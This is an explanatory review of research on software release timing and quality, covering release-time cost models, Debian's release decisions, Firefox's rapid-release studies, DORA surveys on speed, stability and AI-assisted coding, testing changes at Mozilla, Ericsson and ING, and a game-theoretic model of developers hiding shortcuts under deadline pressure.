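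A more serious problem is that a team has to estimate a and b while testing continues. Nagaraju and Fiondella tested this on records of 397 faults from one software project. They assumed costs of $100 to fix a fault before release, $15,000 to fix one afterwards and $20 per unit of testing time, and they re-estimated the model every 500 units. The formula first indicated release at time 30,500. The lowest-cost release time, which they could calculate only from the full record, was 79,397. Releasing at the first signal would have cost $2.32 million, about 21% more than the minimum.

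Waiting until the formula had favoured release 20 more times in a row reduced the excess to about 5%, and waiting until time 51,000 almost removed it. This advice is useful, but it is based on one set of data and invented costs. The researchers also had to assume that the 397 faults were the only ones, which they admit is unlikely. They say most formulas of this kind are "either unused or untested".

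Debian has an informal example of the same difficulty. In August 2008, the developer Bastian Venthur compared the bug count for Lenny with that of the previous version and concluded that Lenny would not come out that year. Linux Magazine's *Debian 5.0 "Lenny" in June 2009?* reported his guess of June 2009. Lenny came out in February 2009, five months after the official target and four months before his guess.

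### Rare faults with enormous costs

The formula treats all faults as equally costly and equally easy to find. This is tolerable when there are many ordinary faults, but not when a single fault could cause a catastrophe.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the program in the example contains such a fault, that each day of testing has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it, and that it would do 1 million in damage if it reached users. An extra day of testing prevents 0.01 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 1 in expected damage, which moves the best release time only from day 60 to day 64. If the damage is 10 million, an extra day prevents 10 in expected damage, more than the 5 it costs, and the best release time is about 19 years away. Hardly anyone could estimate the damage from an unprecedented failure to within a factor of ten, so the calculation is no help in choosing between these release dates.

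If the team ships after 64 days, it still faces an expected loss of nearly 10,000 from this one fault, compared with about 400 for testing and all the ordinary faults together. This loss hardly affects the formula's answer because more testing would barely reduce it. But the team could do other things, such as redesigning the dangerous part, limiting who can use the program or not releasing it. The expected loss is also an average, which is a poor guide when the company or its users could not recover from the actual loss.

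Later researchers have tried to allow for this. *A software cost model with error removal times and risk costs* adds a separate cost for the risk of failure. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) describes an earlier model that makes critical software meet a strict reliability target. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the chance of getting through a further period W without a failure is

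R = e^(−(m(T+W) − m(T))),

a formula that *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) uses. The program in the example has only a 14% chance of running for ten days without a failure if the team releases it on day 60. To reach 95%, the team would have to test until day 133. This is a much stricter gate, but it still counts a misspelt menu and a lost database as one failure each. It also depends on the same estimates of a and b, and a few months of testing may never expose a rare fault.

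### How gates slip and loosen

When the date can move, people keep adding to the release. According to Debian's history, Sarge almost doubled the size of the system, with 9,000 new packages, and its many changes were mostly due to the time it took to freeze and release. Even so, many components were out of date when it appeared. Commercial developers have had similar trouble. Until 2017, Oracle moved Java's release dates to fit a few large features, and Mozilla had a long delay with Firefox 4 before it adopted release trains.

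Debian responded by limiting what could hold up a release. For version 4.0, it separated blockers, which could delay the release, from goals, which could wait for the next one. While preparing Lenny, the release team closed the list of blockers but still accepted new goals, according to an announcement reproduced by LWN, a Linux news site.

A gate can also become looser as the release approaches. Once the team had a target date for Lenny, it intended to move that date only for a technical obstacle or for something so critical that it "could not possibly be handled as an errata", according to the Debian Wiki's *Debian 5.0 Lenny is coming* (2009). Lenny was therefore on something close to a fixed schedule in its last weeks, and Debian was willing to publish some late discoveries as known problems. This may well have been sensible, since a release with thousands of packages will always have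 another bug.

Exceptions can also become routine. Debian promises that its system consists entirely of free software, but the Linux kernel included firmware (small programs that run on hardware devices) whose source code nobody had published. In October 2006, the developers voted to release Etch anyway, giving "priority to the timely release" over sorting out every problem. That option beat further discussion by 271 votes to 42, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2006).

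Two years later, they faced the same question over Lenny. A proposal to delay the release until the firmware problem was solved pointed out that Debian had known about it for two previous releases. Voters preferred the "further discussion" option to this proposal by 226 votes to 117. Debian's *General Resolution* (2008) records that the most popular option was to ship the firmware, but that option fell short of the three-to-one majority it needed. The winning option, which needed only a simple majority, let Debian assume that the firmware complied with its licence unless someone proved otherwise. Its text repeated the sentence about timely release almost word for word. LWN's *Debian votes to move forward with Lenny release* remarked that the problem came up whenever a release was imminent.

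These votes waived a principle about licences rather than a test for faults, so they don't show that Debian shipped worse software. They do show how hard it is to enforce a criterion when the rest of the release is ready and people are waiting for it. Debian's current freeze policy states that exceptions "are not precedents", but in 2008 the developers used an earlier exception as a precedent and copied its wording.

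## Defects that reached users after Firefox changed its schedule

Mozilla moved Firefox to a six-week release train in 2011, which let researchers count the faults that reached users before and after a change of schedule. Nobody had done this for the volunteer projects. Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues published the first comparison, *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, in 2012. In a longer version, Khomh and colleagues added comments from Mozilla staff and a history of Firefox's code. Mozilla fixed its release dates and shortened its cycle at the same time, so neither version can separate the effects of the two changes.

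### How the researchers counted bugs

The study compared 25 public versions released under the old schedule (Firefox 3.6, Firefox 4 and 23 minor updates) with 11 released under the new one (Firefox 5 to 9 and six minor updates). All of them came out in 2010 and 2011.

Mozilla's bug reports did not record which version had the bug, so the researchers identified the version from the crash reports linked to each bug. If these came from several versions, the researchers assigned the bug to the oldest. They counted it as a post-release bug if someone reported it after that version came out.

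This method misses any fault that doesn't crash the browser, such as one that garbles a page or exposes a password. It also makes the newer versions look somewhat better than they were, because a crash that was rare in version 3.6 still counted against 3.6 if a careless change made it common in version 6.

A version that people use for a year will attract more bug reports than one they use for six weeks, even if the two are equally good. The researchers therefore divided each version's count by the number of days until the next major or minor release. Some correction is necessary, but dividing by days assumes that reports arrive at a steady rate. As an invented example, suppose two equally faulty versions each attract 42 reports in their first 42 days and one every ten days after that. If one lasts 42 days and the other lasts a year, the first averages one report a day and the second about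 0.2, so the adjustment makes the short-lived version look about five times worse.

The adjustment also doesn't account for how many people used a version each day. According to the 2012 paper, the previous version's share of crash reports fell below half nine weeks after Firefox 4 came out, but only four weeks after Firefox 7 did. The newer versions may have collected more reports per day simply because people installed them sooner.

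### No clear change in bugs or crashes

The table gives the main results. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were the same.

| Measure | Old system | Release train | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-release bugs per day | Similar | Similar | 0.3 |
| Median crash reports per day | Similar | Similar | 0.73 |
| Median running time before a crash | 660 seconds | 360 seconds | Below 0.001 |
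| Median time to fix a post-release bug | 16 days | 6 days | Below 0.001 |
| Average number of active developers per month | 145 | 227 | Below 0.001 |
| Median share of code changes that fixed bugs | 76% | 88% | 0.003 |

A p-value of 0.3 means that chance alone would produce a gap this big almost a third of the time. A moderate real difference could also produce this result, so it does not show that the bug rates were the same. By a rough calculation, a comparison of 25 versions with 11 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation. With a difference that large, a randomly chosen new version would do worse than a randomly chosen old one about three times in four. The calculation also overstates the study's ability to detect a difference, because it treats the versions as independent when successive updates to version 3.6 were nearly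 the same program.

The crash counts vary even more. Four of the old versions had up to 200,000 crash reports a day, and four others barely reached 10,000. The new versions had around 50,000 or 125,000. The researchers used a rank-sum test, which checks whether one group tends to rank above the other and can easily miss a difference in spread.

Some of the low crash counts probably reflect falling use. Mozilla kept updating version 3.6 until Firefox 8, and from 3.6.18 onwards these updates had fewer than 50,000 crash reports a day. By then, many people had presumably moved to a newer Firefox. The researchers did not divide crashes by the number of users, so the old system may look better than it was.

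### Earlier crashes

The clearest result about quality was unfavourable to the release train. When Firefox crashed, it had typically been running for six minutes instead of eleven. (This is not how long the browser usually ran, because the figure leaves out every session that ended normally.)

The median could also have fallen because of an improvement. If developers fixed a memory leak that used to crash the browser after several hours, most of the remaining crashes would be early ones. After Firefox 4, Mozilla did start a project to reduce memory use. But such a fix should also have reduced the total number of crashes, and the study found no clear sign of that.

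Khomh and colleagues sent their results to six Mozilla employees and got two replies, both from quality assurance engineers who had been there for eight years. One said that the big drop in running time came around the release of Firefox 4 and was probably due to changes in that version. Firefox 4 was the last major version under the old system, so if this engineer is right, the release train can't have caused the drop. The other suspected that merging code was the cause. Mozilla had about 30 branches in development at a time, and faults could appear when developers combined them. Both explanations are plausible, but two replies are too few to decide between them.

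### Faster repairs to a smaller share of bugs

After the schedule change, developers fixed post-release bugs in a median of 6 days, down from 16, and the 2012 paper found that they also fixed high-priority bugs faster. But they fixed a smaller share of post-release bugs. They fixed at least half in almost every version released under the old schedule and in none released under the new one. The share of bugs fixed during testing also fell (p=0.003).

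One engineer wasn't surprised, because the harder bugs "now get pushed out to later releases". The other thought that either Mozilla had become worse at sorting reports or it had more beta users sending them in. Testers reported an average of 10.7 bugs a day before each release under the new system, up from 2.6 under the old one. The medians were much closer, at 1.8 and 1.6, so a few very busy periods must account for most of the increase.

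Another possible explanation is that the researchers had less time to follow the newer bugs. A bug that took 200 days to fix would count as a slow repair in a version from 2010. In a version released 100 days before the researchers collected their data, the same bug would count as unfixed and be left out of the repair times. Repairs would then look faster and less common even if developers worked exactly as before. This may not explain the whole difference, but the study cannot rule it out because it measured repair times only for fixed bugs.

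### What else changed at Mozilla

The engineer who discussed Firefox 4 called it "a crisis time for Firefox and Mozilla" because it had taken so long and been so painful to build. Mozilla responded by adopting the release train, but it also began projects to reduce memory use, make the browser feel faster, prevent crashes and build a phone operating system. Any of these could have affected the crash figures. The early releases on the new schedule also had problems, because Mozilla had built its automation in a hurry.

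In 2012, Khomh and colleagues assumed that the development team stayed largely the same. The longer study found that the number of active developers had grown by more than half, which could by itself explain some of the faster repairs. This growth began well before the release train started.

The researchers tried to address such problems with regressions that included the size and complexity of the code, the number of files changed, the development time and the cycle length. The regressions accounted for about 45% of the variation in daily crashes, 65% in daily bugs and 71% in the share of bugs fixed. The two measures of time contributed most of the explained variation, and the researchers concluded that "it is the choice of release model that counts". This conclusion is too strong, because the memory project, the crash project and other changes also began after Firefox 4, at about the same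 time as cycle length changed, so the regressions' estimate of the effect of cycle length also includes their effects.

The study is good evidence that Firefox did not become dramatically less reliable, but much weaker evidence that the new schedule had no effect on defects that reached users. It can't show how Firefox would have fared in 2011 on its old schedule.

### Security flaws in old and new code

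Clark, Collis and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Moving Targets* (2014) by comparing two editions of Firefox that people used at the same time, the ordinary one and the slower-changing Extended Support Release for organisations. They matched Mozilla's security advisories with its bug database and a national list of vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker could exploit. The comparison covered versions 10 to 20 of the ordinary edition and the two Extended Support Releases from the same period.

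The ordinary edition changed far more than the extended one. From version 5 to version 20, each new ordinary version added an average of 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000, while an update to the extended edition added about 4,700. Yet people disclosed similar numbers of vulnerabilities in versions that were current at the time, 465 in the ordinary edition and 420 in the extended one. All 420 also affected the ordinary edition.

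The researchers also found that, of 617 vulnerabilities disclosed since Firefox adopted its new schedule, only 16% were in code written under that schedule. Fewer than half of those were disclosed while the version that introduced them was still current. Version 19 introduced 35 vulnerabilities, and 70% of these were not disclosed until version 21, twelve weeks later.

Clark and colleagues attribute this to the time attackers need to understand unfamiliar code and adapt their tools. On this account, frequent changes give users a "honeymoon" before anyone exploits the new faults. If they are right, short cycles protect users without improving the code. But the protection lasts only if Mozilla removes the faulty code before attackers have learned it, and Mozilla was adding nearly twice as many lines as it removed. The researchers also knew only when somebody disclosed a vulnerability, and an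 attacker could have found it earlier and kept it secret.

Their comparison has another weakness. Mozilla copied the extended edition from the ordinary one about once a year, so both contained any fault that the release train had introduced by then. The small gap of 45 is therefore better evidence about the risk of running code that is a few months newer than about whether Firefox would have had fewer vulnerabilities if Mozilla had kept its old system.

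The before-and-after figures are more relevant here and less reassuring. People disclosed an average of 22 vulnerabilities every six weeks in the two years before the change and 30 afterwards. Clark and colleagues do not consider this increase of more than a third substantial. The count for a single period ranged from 0 to 76, so the increase could well be due to chance, and most of the vulnerabilities were in older code.

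A Mozilla insider gave a different reason for thinking the change had helped. According to *Rapid releases and security*, developers felt less pressure to rush features in before a freeze, and security reviews could happen earlier because reviewers no longer faced twenty reviews in a month. These changes would mean fewer faults in the new code, whereas the learning curve only delays their discovery. The vulnerability counts can't distinguish between these two effects.

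### Firefox against Chrome

*A tale of two browsers* (Baysal, Davis and Godfrey, 2011) compared Firefox, while it still had long release cycles, with Chrome, which already had short ones. Firefox fixed bugs faster, with a median difference of 16 days, although Khomh and colleagues point out that this was not statistically significant. However, when Khomh and colleagues looked only at Firefox, they found that it fixed bugs faster after it shortened its cycle.

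The two results don't really conflict, because Firefox and Chrome had different developers, code and ways of recording bugs, and any of these could matter more than the schedule. Baysal and colleagues also found that Chrome's users adopted new versions much faster, which they attributed largely to Chrome's compulsory automatic updates. Mozilla was also moving towards automatic updates, which may partly explain why users adopted Firefox's newer versions faster.

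### Eclipse and other projects

One of the Mozilla engineers warned that small projects that copied the release train might not find enough testers. By the engineer's count, Firefox had 25,000 Nightly users and 1.2 million Beta users, far fewer than the 100,000 and ten million Mozilla had estimated in 2011.

The programming tool Eclipse makes a cleaner comparison in one respect, because it had fixed release dates both before and after it changed its cycle length. In 2018, it went from a yearly release to one every 13 weeks. In *On the impact of release policies on bug handling activity*, Abou Khalil, Constantinou and colleagues (2021) examined over 36,000 bug reports from seven yearly and seven quarterly releases and consulted five of the maintainers. They concluded that bug handling kept improving after the switch.

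"Kept improving" is the right description, since the improvement had begun under the yearly schedule. The main measure was the share of resolved bugs that developers had fixed rather than closed as duplicates, invalid or not worth fixing. This share can rise even if developers fix no more of the bugs that users report. During the 3.x series, years before the switch, it rose from 50% to 72%, but the share of reported bugs that developers resolved at all fell from 97% to 67%. Multiplying the two shows that developers fixed about 48% of reported bugs at both the start and the end of the series.

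The change was also smaller for users than it sounds, because Eclipse, like Firefox, had already been releasing something every few months. Two of its later yearly versions had updates in September, December and March, which it dropped when it went quarterly. The study measured how developers handled bugs, not how many faults users encountered per unit of new code, so it only partially replicates the Firefox work.

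Other evidence is even weaker. Abou Khalil and colleagues describe a study of 6,003 Android apps in which those that went from long to short release cycles had the highest median ratings, and those that kept long cycles had the lowest. But a successful app can afford more developers, who can release more often, and star ratings reflect much besides defects. Khomh and colleagues mention that Escrow.com cut its defects by 70% after moving to two-week cycles, but the company reorganised its teams and adopted several other new practices at the same time.

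### Speed and stability in the DORA surveys

The largest body of evidence from ordinary companies comes from DORA, a Google Cloud research group that surveys software professionals every year. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July 2025. It measures speed by how often a team deploys software, how long a finished change takes to reach users and how quickly the team recovers from a failed deployment. It measures instability by the share of deployments that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to an incident.

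DORA sorted the respondents into seven groups. The two that did best, together 40% of respondents, were fast and stable, and DORA concludes that the trade-off between speed and stability is "a myth". But another 15% had stable systems and good products and delivered slowly. DORA presents a further 7% as a warning against "speed without stability", although it also describes these teams as slow.

The survey shows that a team can be fast and stable at once, but it can't show what would happen to a team that sped up. Suppose a team with excellent automated tests has 5% of its deployments fail if it deploys weekly and 8% if it deploys daily. A team with poor tests has 20% fail if it deploys monthly and 30% if it deploys weekly. If the first team deploys daily and the second monthly, a survey will find that the faster team is more stable, even though both teams have more failures when they deploy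 more often.

The failure rate also depends on how many changes go into each deployment. If 5% of changes are faulty and a team deploys them one at a time, 5% of its deployments fail. If it deploys the same changes ten at a time, about 40% fail, because one faulty change makes the whole deployment fail. Users get the same number of faults either way. Smaller deployments make it easier to find the faulty change, but a lower failure rate doesn't prove that fewer faults reached users.

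DORA's measures of speed do not record whether a team works to fixed dates. About 16% of respondents said their teams deployed on demand, several times a day. Such a team may have no release calendar but put every change through a strict automatic gate. Its success is evidence for small changes and good tests, but provides little evidence for or against fixed release dates.

### AI-assisted coding

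DORA's recent surveys suggest that delivering software faster can make it less stable. Its 2024 survey linked greater use of AI with slower and less stable delivery. The 2025 survey linked it with faster delivery, but still "often at the cost of stability" (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*). DORA's explanation is that teams now produce changes faster than their testing and other controls can handle, and that well-run teams gain more from AI than badly run ones.

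As quoted by RedMonk (2025), the estimate is that, of two people with the same traits, environment and processes, the one who uses AI more will *report* more instability. This is more careful than DORA's executive summary, which states that AI adoption increases instability. The estimate adjusts only for the differences that DORA measured. If managers push AI hardest on teams with urgent deadlines, for example, the deadlines could be causing some of the failures. The link between AI use and speed also changed within a year, which suggests that these results go out of date quickly as the tools and people's use of them change.

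*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post about DORA's report on the returns from AI, gives figures that look more alarming. It reports that incidents per pull request (a proposed change to the code) rose 242% and monthly incidents rose nearly 60%. These figures can't both describe the same teams if AI also increased their output. With about 3.4 times as many incidents per pull request but only 1.6 times as many per month, the teams must have made less than half as many pull requests. The two figures presumably come from different samples or kinds of average.

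According to the same post, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% in DORA's model. With that increase, a team that also doubled its deployments would have 2.4 times as many failures.

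## What shorter cycles did to testing

Firefox's six-week release cycle left testers much less time for each version, but Khomh and colleagues found no clear rise in the bugs that reached users. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues (2013) examined how the testing changed. They analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 different tests from June 2006 to June 2012, and asked a Mozilla test engineer about the results by email. Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues (2015) published a longer version under the same title, with a review of earlier research.

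The records came from Litmus, a database that Mozilla used to organise testing by staff and volunteers. About nine in ten of the tests were manual. In one manual test, the tester visited two websites, clicked Back twice and Forward twice, and checked that the right pages appeared. About 98% of test runs passed.

### More runs of fewer tests

The researchers treated every version Mozilla published as a release, including alphas, betas and minor updates. By that count, the median gap between releases fell from 26 days to 7. The median number of test runs per day rose from about 51 to 127.

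But testers were repeating a smaller set of tests. They ran almost 1,100 different tests on version 4, the last major version under the old system, but 270 on version 5 and about 100 on version 12. The number of different tests per day hardly changed, with a median of 10.7 before and 14 after (p=0.855). This daily figure is misleading because a longer testing period adds few new tests. Under the new system, testers had usually run 90% of a version's tests within a week.

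Multiplying the daily medians by the median gaps gives rough estimates for a single release. Before the change, a typical release got about 1,300 test runs covering 280 different tests. Afterwards, it got about 900 runs covering 100 tests. Each release therefore had less testing in total, but testers ran each remaining test about nine times instead of five.

The figures for operating systems need the same correction. The number tested per day rose from 0.27 to 1.29, which the researchers describe as an increase of almost 400%, but this works out at a rise from about seven systems per release to nine. Over the whole life of a major version, the number fell from between 12 and 17 to 9 in most cases. The engineer explained that Mozilla now spread the systems across betas, for example by testing Windows 7 in one and Windows XP in another. A fault that affected only Windows XP could therefore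 go unnoticed for a beta or more.

Testers also ran nearly the same tests from one release to the next. The median similarity rose from 0.77 to 0.98, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means identical. In the records, successive major versions from version 7 onwards shared at least about 65% of their tests, and versions 11 and 12 had the same ones. This doesn't fit the engineer's guess that about 80% of tests covered features and changed with each major version. Either feature tests stayed in use for several versions or there were fewer of them than the engineer thought.

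### Separating cycle length from the release model

Mozilla began to release more often when it adopted the release train, late in the period studied, so the researchers used partial correlations to separate the effects of the release model, the time between releases and the age of the project.

A correlation of this kind measures how consistently two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. A partial correlation does the same after removing the part that other quantities can account for. To see whether the release model affected the number of test runs, the researchers in effect compared old and new releases that came after similar gaps, allowing for a gradual trend over time. They could do this because some releases under the old system also came only days apart.

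The last three columns of the table give partial correlations, and an asterisk marks those with a p-value below 0.05. A negative number under "longer gap" means releases with shorter gaps had more of that item per day.

| Daily measure | Old median | New median | New release model | Longer gap | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 50.9 | 127.3 | 0.03 | −0.41* | 0.05 |
| Different tests | 10.7 | 14.0 | −0.23* | −0.59* | 0.02 |
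| Testers | 1.67 | 1.00 | −0.22* | −0.33* | −0.07 |
| Builds tested | 0.43 | 0.25 | −0.11* | −0.26* | −0.18* |

Shorter gaps between releases account for the whole rise in daily test runs. This is plausible because testers must repeat some checks for every release, however little has changed. If a team runs the same 100 tests on each release, it averages 4 runs a day when it releases every 25 days and 20 when it releases every 5, but no release is any better tested.

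The results for different tests and for testers show the opposite pattern. Under the old system, releases with short gaps had many different tests per day, but new releases with equally short gaps had fewer. This drop appears only after adjusting for the gap, so the raw medians don't show it. The shorter cycle therefore can't fully explain the narrower testing, and Mozilla must also have changed how it tested.

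The release model, as the researchers use the term, marks whether a release came before or after the switch. It therefore covers both the fixed dates and everything else that Mozilla changed at about that time. According to the engineer, Mozilla automated all its basic weekly tests and many of its beta tests when it switched. Litmus no longer included tests of Firefox in different languages because Mozilla had automated them. Some of the apparent narrowing may therefore be a move to automated testing that Litmus didn't record.

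Adjusting for the date doesn't solve this problem, because it removes a gradual trend but not a sudden change in 2011. The correlation between release model and date was 0.63. It would have been at most about 0.67 if all 71 new releases had come after all 142 old ones, so the effects of release model and date were almost impossible to separate.

The old releases that followed each other closely may also be a poor comparison. The researchers suggest that many were urgent fixes, which needed thorough testing because they went straight to millions of users. An ordinary beta under the new system would look less thoroughly tested than these, even if Mozilla tested its betas as broadly as before.

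### Fewer volunteers, more contractors

Litmus recorded 6,010 testers under the old system and 105 under the new one. These totals overstate the drop, because they cover almost five years of the old system and just over one year of the new. But version 4 alone had about 1,900 testers, while Firefox 10, the most heavily tested of the new versions, had 34. The study counted 6,058 testers in all, which implies that only 57 people took part under both systems.

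With fewer testers, the median workload rose from 35 to 120 runs per tester per day. The engineer said that Mozilla's core testing team stayed about the same size but the number of contractors nearly doubled, because Mozilla could bring in contractors faster than it could hire. Other Mozilla projects had also affected the number of testers, so the release train may not have caused the whole decline.

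The engineer saw both good and bad in the result. The new system's greatest strength was that testers could concentrate on "deep diving into a few areas". They had "cut the fat" and put less effort into checking that older features and systems still worked. They focused instead on parts of Firefox that often broke, such as the Flash plugin, on recent faults that had forced an emergency release, and on risky new features.

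The weakest point in testing was that Mozilla struggled to build a large community of testers whose computers and habits resembled the public's. It often didn't hear about problems until after a release, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers".

These two judgements are compatible. When 98% of runs pass, a team that can tell which tests almost never fail can save a lot of time by dropping them, and it loses little. Past faults are a reasonable guide to where similar faults will appear, but a poor guide to new kinds of fault or those that appear only on unusual computers, which a large group of volunteers is more likely to run into by accident. Mäntylä and colleagues suggest that the larger community might have caught some faults sooner, which could explain why Firefox crashed earlier in use after the change, but no one has tested this.

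The study covers one project, and its account of the reasons for the changes comes from one engineer. It also leaves out much of Mozilla's testing, because Litmus did not record automated tests or the daily use of early versions by Mozilla's own people, and only 27% of alpha releases used it at all. Testing seemed to move closer to the release date, from an average of about nine days before it to about one and a half, but the engineer doubted that deadlines had become more important and thought they had always driven testing.

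### Why slow tests suffer first

Mäntylä and colleagues reviewed 24 papers found through database searches and a similar number found by other means. Many relied on interviews or surveys, and the companies that moved to shorter cycles had often reorganised their teams and adopted other new methods at the same time. The review is therefore a better guide to what developers complain about than to how much testing they lost. Several papers describe trouble with tests that take a long time or must cover many combinations of hardware and software.

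These tests would suffer because running them is only part of the work. *Formalizing Regression Testing for Agile and Continuous Integration Environments*, a 2025 paper, points out that setting up a test environment and checking the results also take time. Suppose a team spends a fifth of each cycle on testing and needs two days of that for setup and checking, however long the cycle is. A cycle of 50 working days leaves eight days to run tests, and a cycle of 15 leaves one. The cycle is 70% shorter, but the time for running tests has fallen by almost 90%, and a three-day stress test no longer fits.

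Automation can help with some of this. In a large 2012 survey of software developers, cited in the review, 74% of respondents used unit tests, which check small pieces of code, but only 27% had automated acceptance tests, which check whether the product does what its users need. In another survey, just 6% agreed that automated tests could fully replace manual ones. One Indian company recorded its testers' actions on screen and replayed them automatically, but had trouble recognising when a replayed test had failed, so it had people watch the replays.

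Slow tests can also run alongside other work. A contractor for the US Department of Defense faced three stages of outside testing that could take up to nine months. It partly solved the problem by having these tests start at the same time as its own.

### Whole-system tests at Ericsson

For *The effect of moving from a plan-driven to an incremental software development approach* (2010), Petersen and Wohlin interviewed 33 people at a Swedish site of the telecoms company Ericsson in late 2007. Ericsson had replaced projects of one to two years with projects of about three months, each done by a team of six or seven. The teams added their work to a shared version of the system, which Ericsson tested in four-week cycles. Work that arrived late or failed the tests waited for the next cycle, as on a release train. Ericsson did not send every tested version to customers, so the change affected development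 more directly than release dates.

Thirteen interviewees said that test coverage had suffered under the old system of long projects, because testing came last and earlier delays left less time for it. Four complained of low coverage under the new system, for different reasons. Ericsson's whole-system tests, which included stability, security and performance under heavy load, took too long, and developers lacked hardware powerful enough to run them earlier. Interviewees also worried about fitting everything into three months. Because developers and testers now worked in the same team, they influenced each other's ideas about what to test, which narrowed the testing.

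The fall from thirteen complaints to four is weak evidence of improvement, because only 18 of the interviewees had completed a project under the new system and Ericsson's management strongly supported it.

The early tests seem to have improved, according to Ericsson's own figures. Of the faults that testers found in the whole system, the share that earlier tests should have caught fell from 31% to 19%. These were not defect escapes. The number fell from 30 to 20, so testers found about 100 faults in each period, and a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The researchers could not check how Ericsson had collected the data, and Petersen worked there.

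If the improvement was real, it came in the quick tests that teams could run on their own work. There was still too little time for the slow tests of the whole system.

### Fast and slow teams at ING

Cycle length is easier to isolate at the Dutch bank ING, because all 611 of its software teams planned their releases for specific dates. Kula, Rastogi and colleagues (2019), in *Releasing Fast and Slow*, compared the 433 teams that released at least every three weeks with the 178 that took longer. They also sent a survey to 1,803 employees, and 461 responded.

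The researchers had data for 190 of the teams on branch coverage, the share of alternative paths through a program that the tests have tried. The median was 68% for fast releases and 49% for slow ones. The two groups overlapped considerably, and a randomly chosen fast release would have higher coverage than a randomly chosen slow one about 64% of the time.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the narrowing at Mozilla, because the two studies measured different things. High branch coverage doesn't show that a whole system works under heavy load or on every kind of computer. Developers in ING's fast teams also described an approach similar to Mozilla's. They said they tested more continuously and concentrated on new and risky features, but spent less time creating regression tests, which check that existing features still work.

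Teams at ING couldn't drop security tests. Before any release, the bank's central security department had to review the code and carry out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into the software. Teams postponed releases when the security staff were unavailable or found something that needed fixing, so in practice ING had a readiness gate inside a fixed schedule. One respondent complained that the bank's emphasis on security was "effectively killing off agility".

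Fast teams were late more often. In data from 102 teams, 19% of the fast teams delivered at least three-quarters of their releases on time, compared with 32% of the slow teams. The fast teams' delays were shorter, with a median of 6 days instead of 15. Security was only one cause of delay, and respondents from fast teams most often blamed dependence on other teams' work and on shared infrastructure.

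Kula and colleagues acknowledge that the fast teams may have had easier software to release. ING had encouraged every team to shorten its cycle, and those that hadn't may have been working on harder or more security-sensitive projects. The coverage comparison could also make fast releases look better than they were, because the researchers classified each release by how long it actually took. A release planned for two weeks that had problems and took four counted as slow. The comparison of delays avoids this bias because the researchers classified those releases by their planned dates.

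## How deadline pressure changes testers' and managers' behaviour

A developer who is about to miss a deadline can ask for more time, work faster, or leave something out and hope nobody notices. The third option can defeat a release train, because a release manager can hold back unfinished work only if somebody admits it is unfinished. Robert Austin of Harvard Business School modelled this choice in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). His model covers deadlines for individual tasks rather than release dates, but a fixed release date usually creates many such deadlines.

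### Austin's model of shortcuts

Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, report to a manager who cannot detect shortcuts. Each has a probability p of getting an unrealistic deadline, which they can meet only by taking a shortcut that lowers quality. Neither knows whether the other's deadline is realistic.

In the model in *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021), Ana looks bad and incurs a career penalty C if she admits that she is late while Ben appears to be on time, whether honestly or not. If both admit being late, neither incurs C. Poor quality harms the company's reputation and therefore both developers, who each incur a penalty of Q1 if one of them takes a shortcut and Q2 if both do. C is larger than Q2, which is larger than Q1.

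Now suppose Ana has an unrealistic deadline and expects Ben to be honest. Admitting the delay will cost her C only if Ben's deadline was realistic, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. A shortcut costs Q1. Honesty is cheaper when

p > 1 − Q1/C.

The table shows Ana's expected costs if C is 4, Q1 is 2 and Q2 is 3. With these numbers, the critical value of p is 50%.

| Chance of an unrealistic deadline | What Ben does if his deadline is unrealistic | Ana's cost if she admits the delay | Ana's cost if she takes a shortcut |
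|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Admits the delay | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 40% | Takes a shortcut | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 90% | Admits the delay | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 90% | Takes a shortcut | 5.8 | 2.9 |

At 40%, Ana is better off taking a shortcut whatever Ben does. Both developers therefore take one whenever they need to, and 40% of tasks contain shortcuts. At 90%, Ben is probably late as well, so Ana can admit her delay without standing out, and Austin expects no shortcuts. In this model, adding slack to the schedule, as managers usually do to protect quality, can lead to more shortcuts. If they add enough slack to reduce p from 60% to 40%, shortcuts go from none to 40% of tasks. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, gave the advice in the title of a 2001 press release, *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study*.

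The advice depends on Ana trusting Ben. If she expects him to take shortcuts, she should take them too, even at 90%. Austin therefore has to assume that the pair will settle on honesty because it is better for both of them. With the penalties in the table, Ana does better by being honest at 90% only if she thinks Ben is at least 64% likely to be honest. At 60%, the threshold rises to 87%.

The model also leaves out exhaustion, overtime and the possibility that a good developer resigns. It requires the manager to tolerate most tasks being late, which is hard to do with a fixed release date unless unfinished work can wait for the next release.

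A less drastic remedy would be to reduce the penalty for lateness. If C were 1 instead of 4, Ana would do better to admit the delay whatever Ben did, at any value of p below 100%. This drops Austin's assumption that the career penalty is the largest of the three, but it may fairly describe a release train on which the only penalty for being late is a short wait.

### What students did when they played the game

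Basten and colleagues first tested the model in two experiments with students at a German university, using the penalties in the table. In the first, 48 students played in pairs for 48 rounds, changing partners halfway through, and only chose between high and low quality. In the second, 124 students did small web-programming tasks over 11 rounds. In both, students earned more money for incurring fewer penalties.

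The last column below comes from dividing the number of shortcuts by the total number of tasks, including those with realistic deadlines.

| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | Shortcuts, as a share of unrealistic deadlines | Shortcuts, as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| First | 60% | 42% | 25% |
| First | 75% | 44% | 33% |
| First | 90% | 21% | 19% |
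| Second | 40% | 58% | 26% |
| Second | 50% | 45% | 24% |
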